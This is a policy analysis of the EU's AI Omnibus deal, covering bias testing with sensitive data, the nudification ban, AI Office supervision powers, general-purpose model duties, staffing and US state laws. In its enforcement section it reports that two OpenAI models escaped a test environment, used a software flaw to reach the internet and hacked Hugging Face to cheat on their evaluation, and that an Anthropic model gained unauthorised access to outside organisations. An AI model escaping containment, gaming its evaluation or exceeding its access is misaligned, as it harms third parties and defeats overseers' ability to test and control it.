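| Allow the use of sensitive data to find bias only where strictly necessary | Applies the strict test to everyone | Yes |
| Outside the high-risk tier, allow it only where the bias could do serious harm | Requires a likely effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, or illegal discrimination | Mostly |
| Give examples of such cases | A recital mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences | Yes |
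| Keep the registration of exempt systems | Keeps it, without the provider's reasons | Partly |
| Company size is a poor guide to the harm AI can do | Extends relief based on size | No |
| Involve data protection authorities in the EU-level sandbox | Requires the AI Office to involve them | Yes |
| Settle in the Act which of those authorities is responsible | Leaves the details to the Commission | No |
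| National authorities may be powerless if the AI Office does not act | AI Office must respond to their requests within four months and justify a refusal | Partly |
| Give bodies that protect fundamental rights prompt answers, and leave their existing powers intact | A recital provides for both | Yes |
| Keep companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | Keeps a softer duty and adds one for the Commission and governments | Partly |
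| A movable start date could undermine legal certainty | Sets fixed dates | Yes |
| Consider keeping the old date for some high-risk duties, such as transparency | Postpones them all | No |
| Keep any delay as short as possible | Uses the latest dates the Commission had proposed | No |

Parliament and the Council closely followed the data protection authorities' advice on personal data, their area of expertise, but ignored their advice on timing and company size, which mattered more to business.

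The authorities were more relaxed about sensitive data than the rights groups. EDPB and EDPS supported its wider use in bias testing in principle, because undetected bias can harm far more people than the tests do. EDRi fears that companies will come to see using such data as a normal part of AI, and doubts that replacing names with codes protects anyone now that AI tools can re-identify people. The authorities' argument is stronger where a company really is testing for bias. The rights groups are more convincing on supervision, because systems outside the high-risk tier face few other duties under the Act and regulators will find misuse harder to spot.

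On registration, the deal gives the authorities little of what they wanted. They wanted to keep the public entry so that people could see why a provider considered its system harmless, and so that providers would think twice before claiming the exemption. Parliament and the Council removed the summary that served both purposes to save companies less than €100 each, an amount the authorities had already called negligible.

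The authorities did not reject the delay outright, and accepted that some of the reasons for it were "at least partially objective". The opinion's most useful suggestion was to keep the transparency duties on schedule, which would have given companies more time where they needed standards without delaying protection elsewhere. The authorities had also opposed, as early as 2021, the exemption for systems already on the market, which the deal lengthened.

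### The missing impact assessment

EDRi and its partners also object to how the Commission prepared the bill. They say it relied on "reality checks" (discussions about how a law works in practice) held mainly with industry. They add that it made poor use of the AI Act's own advisory forum and never properly assessed the effects on the public.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had found similar faults in three earlier proposals on sustainability rules for companies (the first omnibus), farm subsidies and migrant smuggling. In each case the Commission had skipped an impact assessment and a public consultation because the matter was urgent.

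The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) finds that the Commission's rules allow shortcuts in urgent cases but do not define urgency, so the Commission had justified shortcuts by citing anything from farmers' protests to its leaders' changing priorities. The decision also finds that the Commission kept poor records of who had approved the shortcuts and published its evidence late. For the first omnibus, its own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The Ombudsman concluded in November 2025 that these failings together amounted to maladministration.

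The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to hurry. It promised to record and explain future exceptions and to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal. In April 2026 it listed what could make a proposal urgent: a crisis, the consequences of not acting, a legal deadline, or a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The last item is broad enough to cover almost anything, as the organisations that had complained pointed out. The European Ombudsman closed the cases in June 2026. She welcomed the Commission's constructive tone but found its promises unclear, and said she would keep watching.

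Her findings do not cover the AI Omnibus, which compares well with the earlier bills in some respects. The Commission held several consultations and published its supporting analysis with the proposal. It also faced a real legal deadline, 2 August 2026.

That deadline justified rushing only the changes to the dates. Caroli notes that the Commission could have made those in a separate "quick fix", which Parliament and the Council might have passed in a couple of months. The Commission would then have had time to study the other changes. A proper assessment would have had to cover what people lose through the delay and the exemption for existing systems.

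Even that would not have covered the machinery exemption, because the Commission never proposed it. Parliament and the Council added it without using the common costing method that Draghi had asked for.

The same dispute has now moved to the data omnibus. According to a November study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's bill would weaken employees' rights over their data. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR to obtain their data from the company and defend their rights at work. The Commission proposed this bill without a full impact assessment too, but Parliament has not yet taken a position on it and could still ask for an assessment.

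## Is the EU retreating from regulating AI?

Some observers see the deal as a retreat under pressure from business and the US government. Others see it as an adjustment that keeps the AI Act's design, or as a postponement that settles very little.

The press and the Act's supporters tend to say the EU is retreating. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, based on more than 20 interviews. They found that the Act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale, because fears about competitiveness had slowed it and tight budgets had hampered its enforcement. The rights groups that opposed the deal in June give a similar account.

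The European Commission describes the deal as an adjustment. On the day of the agreement, it said the deal would help businesses apply the Act "while maintaining its benefits for European society, safety and fundamental rights". Parliament and the Council make the same claim in the recitals. Raposo, who wrote of a "frozen clock", comes closest to calling the deal a mere postponement.

Each view implies something different about which rules the EU would loosen and what it would do next.

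| View | Which rules the EU would loosen | How it would treat the rest of the Act | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Those that large companies and Washington dislike most | Enforce it softly | More loosening |
| Adjustment | Those that companies cannot yet follow | Apply it on time and enforce it | High-risk duties begin on the new dates |
| Postponement | Whichever have the nearest deadline | Leave the hard questions open | Another delay as December 2027 approaches |

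The EU could also be retreating on hiring software while doing more about chatbots, so the parts of the Act need separate tests.

### The ban on sexual images made without consent

The most visible addition is a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

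Parliament and the Council added the ban on AI nudification tools after the Grok scandal, in which users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Michael McNamara led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

A provider obviously breaks the ban if it sells an app for "undressing" people. It can also be liable for a system it built for something else, but only if all of these conditions hold:

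- The system's design or abilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible.
- A user can obtain the output without significant technical changes to the system.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that it notices or that others report.

Suppose a company sells an image editor for product photographs, and a user uploads a picture of a colleague and asks the editor to remove the colleague's clothes. The company breaks the ban if the editor does this whenever someone asks and the company has no serious safeguards, but probably not if the user first has to download the underlying model and retrain it.

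Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and output, and detecting abuse. The law is unclear about how well they must work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the output, while a recital accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Under the recital, providers should also anticipate common ways to bypass a filter. Developers who release a model openly must still correct misuse, but what counts as reasonable depends on how they released it.

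Intimate images are banned only if they realistically depict an identifiable person, though the scene need not be realistic. A lifelike nude image of a real politician on the moon would be illegal, but a cartoon would not. Brightening an existing intimate photograph is also allowed because it exposes nothing new. The ban on child sexual abuse material has exceptions for police work and for testing whether a system complies.

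The EU's ban on AI nudification apps prohibits use by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI privately. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate would normally have to answer under criminal law instead. Stanciuc (2026) therefore overstates the ban's scope in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* by writing that it also covers anyone who uses an app to make such images.

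Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest fines. But 81 members of Parliament warned in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reports. The Commission's guidelines are also late. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Providers therefore have to follow the ban without final guidance, the same problem that led the EU to postpone the high-risk duties.

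The ban on nudification apps shows that a simplification bill could still add a serious prohibition. But it is weak evidence against a retreat, because few companies wanted to defend these apps, and a government can ban them while loosening rules that businesses care about more.

### One supervisor for the largest AI companies

The change in supervision matters more to the large developers. The deal makes the AI Office the only authority that supervises two groups of systems:

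- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on the model of another company in the same group;
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online services, defines "very large" services as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Grok falls into both groups because its developer also makes the model behind it and X is a very large platform. ChatGPT also falls into both because, according to Uuk, the Commission has designated it as a very large search engine, and its developer makes the underlying model too.

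National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system, even when a company has built the system on its own model. These include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities and banks. National authorities also still supervise most deployers. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but a national authority would supervise the supermarket chain that used the tool.

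The text signed by the European Union gives the AI Office strong powers over these systems. The office can order a company to explain its system and give access to it. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but not whether it is necessary.

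The AI Office can open an investigation when it suspects a breach. It must give the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the law. It can then order changes and impose fines up to the Act's usual ceilings. It must publish the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A company that still refuses to comply faces a further penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, or €100 million a day, that is up to €5 million a day.

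A company can also end an investigation by offering commitments. For example, a chatbot's developer might promise to mark all the chatbot's images properly within two months. If the AI Office considers this sufficient, it can make the promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise or gave false information, or if the facts change. Commitments can stop harm sooner than a long dispute, but the public may never learn whether the company broke the law.

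For AI in very large platforms, the Commission's AI Office is supposed to start from the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires. But a recital says that officials may use information gathered under either the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, wants the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments. The recital could make that harder when a company has something to hide.

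The deal best answers Draghi's complaint about inconsistent enforcement by giving these cases to a single authority, the AI Office. OpenAI, for example, no longer has to satisfy 27 supervisors on how it designs ChatGPT. This change is hard to describe as a retreat. But the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, so for now the office's new role mainly covers the bans and the transparency duties.

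### The duties on general-purpose models

The deal left in place the duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data, though some openly released models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

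Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The deal removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through an implementing act, but companies can still rely on one that the Commission and the member states find adequate.

The deal tightens the rules for model developers in one respect. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access it will give, and the deal adds fines for suppliers that don't. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models.

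These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Omnibus entered into force six days before that date, so Parliament and the Council could have used it to postpone these powers too. They did not, which is evidence against the view that the EU is retreating under American pressure.

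### What the Commission has done with its power

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers, found the AI Office "very cooperative" before August. In its requests, the Office now assumes that companies have already prepared.

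More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The post describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data. In an interview relayed by InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Henna Virkkunen said some of the companies were Chinese.

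The hardest case began in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer.

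The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had decided that the documents they volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test. The Act generally exempts testing done before a company releases a model. That exemption made more sense when a failed test could harm only the company running it. The companies' position is weaker for any model that was already on sale in the EU, because a provider has to manage systemic risks for as long as it offers the model.

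The Commission has sounded confident in its rules. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

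Lawmakers are less satisfied. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the original Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

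The steps reported so far are requests for information, and no fine or recall has followed. Four months is too short to conclude that enforcement is weak. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, more than two years after the law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. But AI models change much faster than social networks, so a decision that takes two years could concern a model that nobody uses any more.

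### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

In July the unit in charge of evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. By late September the AI Office's safety unit had about 40, according to the *New York Times*. The safety unit is only part of the AI Office, but it has little more than one person for each company that received a request, and that ratio leaves out the work added by the new duties on AI systems.

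Parliament and the Council wrote into the Act that the AI Office must receive "adequate resources", and in a recital they called for enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge. They gave no figure in either place and left the funding to the EU's normal budget negotiations. The Commission had even expected central supervision to reduce the number of staff needed across public authorities.

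The AI Office can do more with its staff by appointing outside experts and auditors, borrowing investigators from national authorities, and making companies that break the rules pay for the investigation. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, for companies that build on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers, who could tell it more about an AI company than weeks of correspondence would.

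Experienced staff are still needed to judge whether a developer's safety tests are adequate. Virkkunen said some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate. The staff shortage is better evidence of half-hearted regulation than anything in the deal's wording, although a new authority usually needs time to recruit.

Many member states were also late in preparing to enforce the act. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had reportedly told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. National authorities will enforce most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, so if a member state is still unprepared in late 2027, companies would have a new reason to ask for more time.

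### Conduct beyond the AI Act

The Commission has used other digital laws against large American companies despite Washington's objections. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest technology companies can use their power over users and competitors. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the DSA, eleven days after Howard Lutnick offered a deal on steel in return for looser technology rules. These fines were small for companies of that size, but they show that the Commission has not simply given way to Washington.

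In 2026 it also applied the DSA to AI. Besides designating ChatGPT, it sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the new ban took effect. Stanciuc reports that the companies must explain how nudification apps reach users through their services and what they have done about it. This is a practical way to enforce the ban, since an app's developer may be harder to find than the store that distributes it.

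The Commission's record on new laws is mixed. In 2025 it dropped a bill that would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, and Voss complains that it has neglected the subject since. That decision is stronger evidence of a retreat than the AI Omnibus is. Yet the Commission has also proposed new technology laws. In *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*, LaCasse reports that von der Leyen promised in September 2026 to restrict young people's use of social media.

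### American states are adding rules too

Stan (2026) reports in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that Virkkunen says the US is arriving at the same protections as the EU through US courts and state laws. She rejects the assumption, often made in arguments for loosening EU rules, that Europe regulates alone.

The claim is broadly right for the developers of the most capable models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly independent audits from 2028.

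The three state laws overlap mainly with the EU's duties on models with systemic risk, which the deal did not postpone. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its turnover, which can exceed $1 billion for a large company, whereas New York's fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation. But Illinois goes further than the EU on independent audits. The state laws lend less support to the EU's high-risk duties, because they do not regulate the maker of an ordinary hiring tool.

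### Which view fits best?

The deal is partly a retreat, above all in its lasting exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. Late standards could justify a delay, but not an exemption that lets a company sell an unchanged hiring tool for years after the standards arrive. However, a retreat does not explain why the EU kept the duties on powerful models, began to enforce them on time and gave the AI Office more power over the companies that make them.

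The Commission's word, "adjustment", fits the new supervision well and the new dates reasonably well, but it doesn't fit that exemption well either. "Postponement" fits the rules for AI in products, where the Commission still has to decide which duties to limit, but not the rules for AI models, which the EU is already enforcing.

The EU has eased its demands on the many companies that make or use AI for ordinary purposes, while concentrating supervision on a few large developers. The deal does little to weaken protection against an AI agent escaping its developer's control, but it leaves job applicants rejected by a hiring tool in 2027 with less protection.

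### Another delay, or tighter rules?

In autumn 2026, most public pressure was for tighter rules. In her annual speech in September, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced models and promised to work more closely on safety with Canada, the UK and other countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Some members of Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act. According to Uuk, the EU has also backed a Finnish and Norwegian plan, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

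A new EU law on powerful models is still uncertain. The *New York Times* reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Virkkunen's view that the current Act is adequate also makes it harder for the Commission to argue for a stricter one. A narrow amendment on dangerous tests before release would address the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed without reopening the rest of the Act.

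Pressure to delay the high-risk duties again would probably come later, from companies and governments that are unprepared. The Commission cannot move the dates on its own, because they are set in the law, which Parliament and the Council would have to amend again. The AI Omnibus took eight months to pass under heavy time pressure. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the Annex III duties begin on 2 December.
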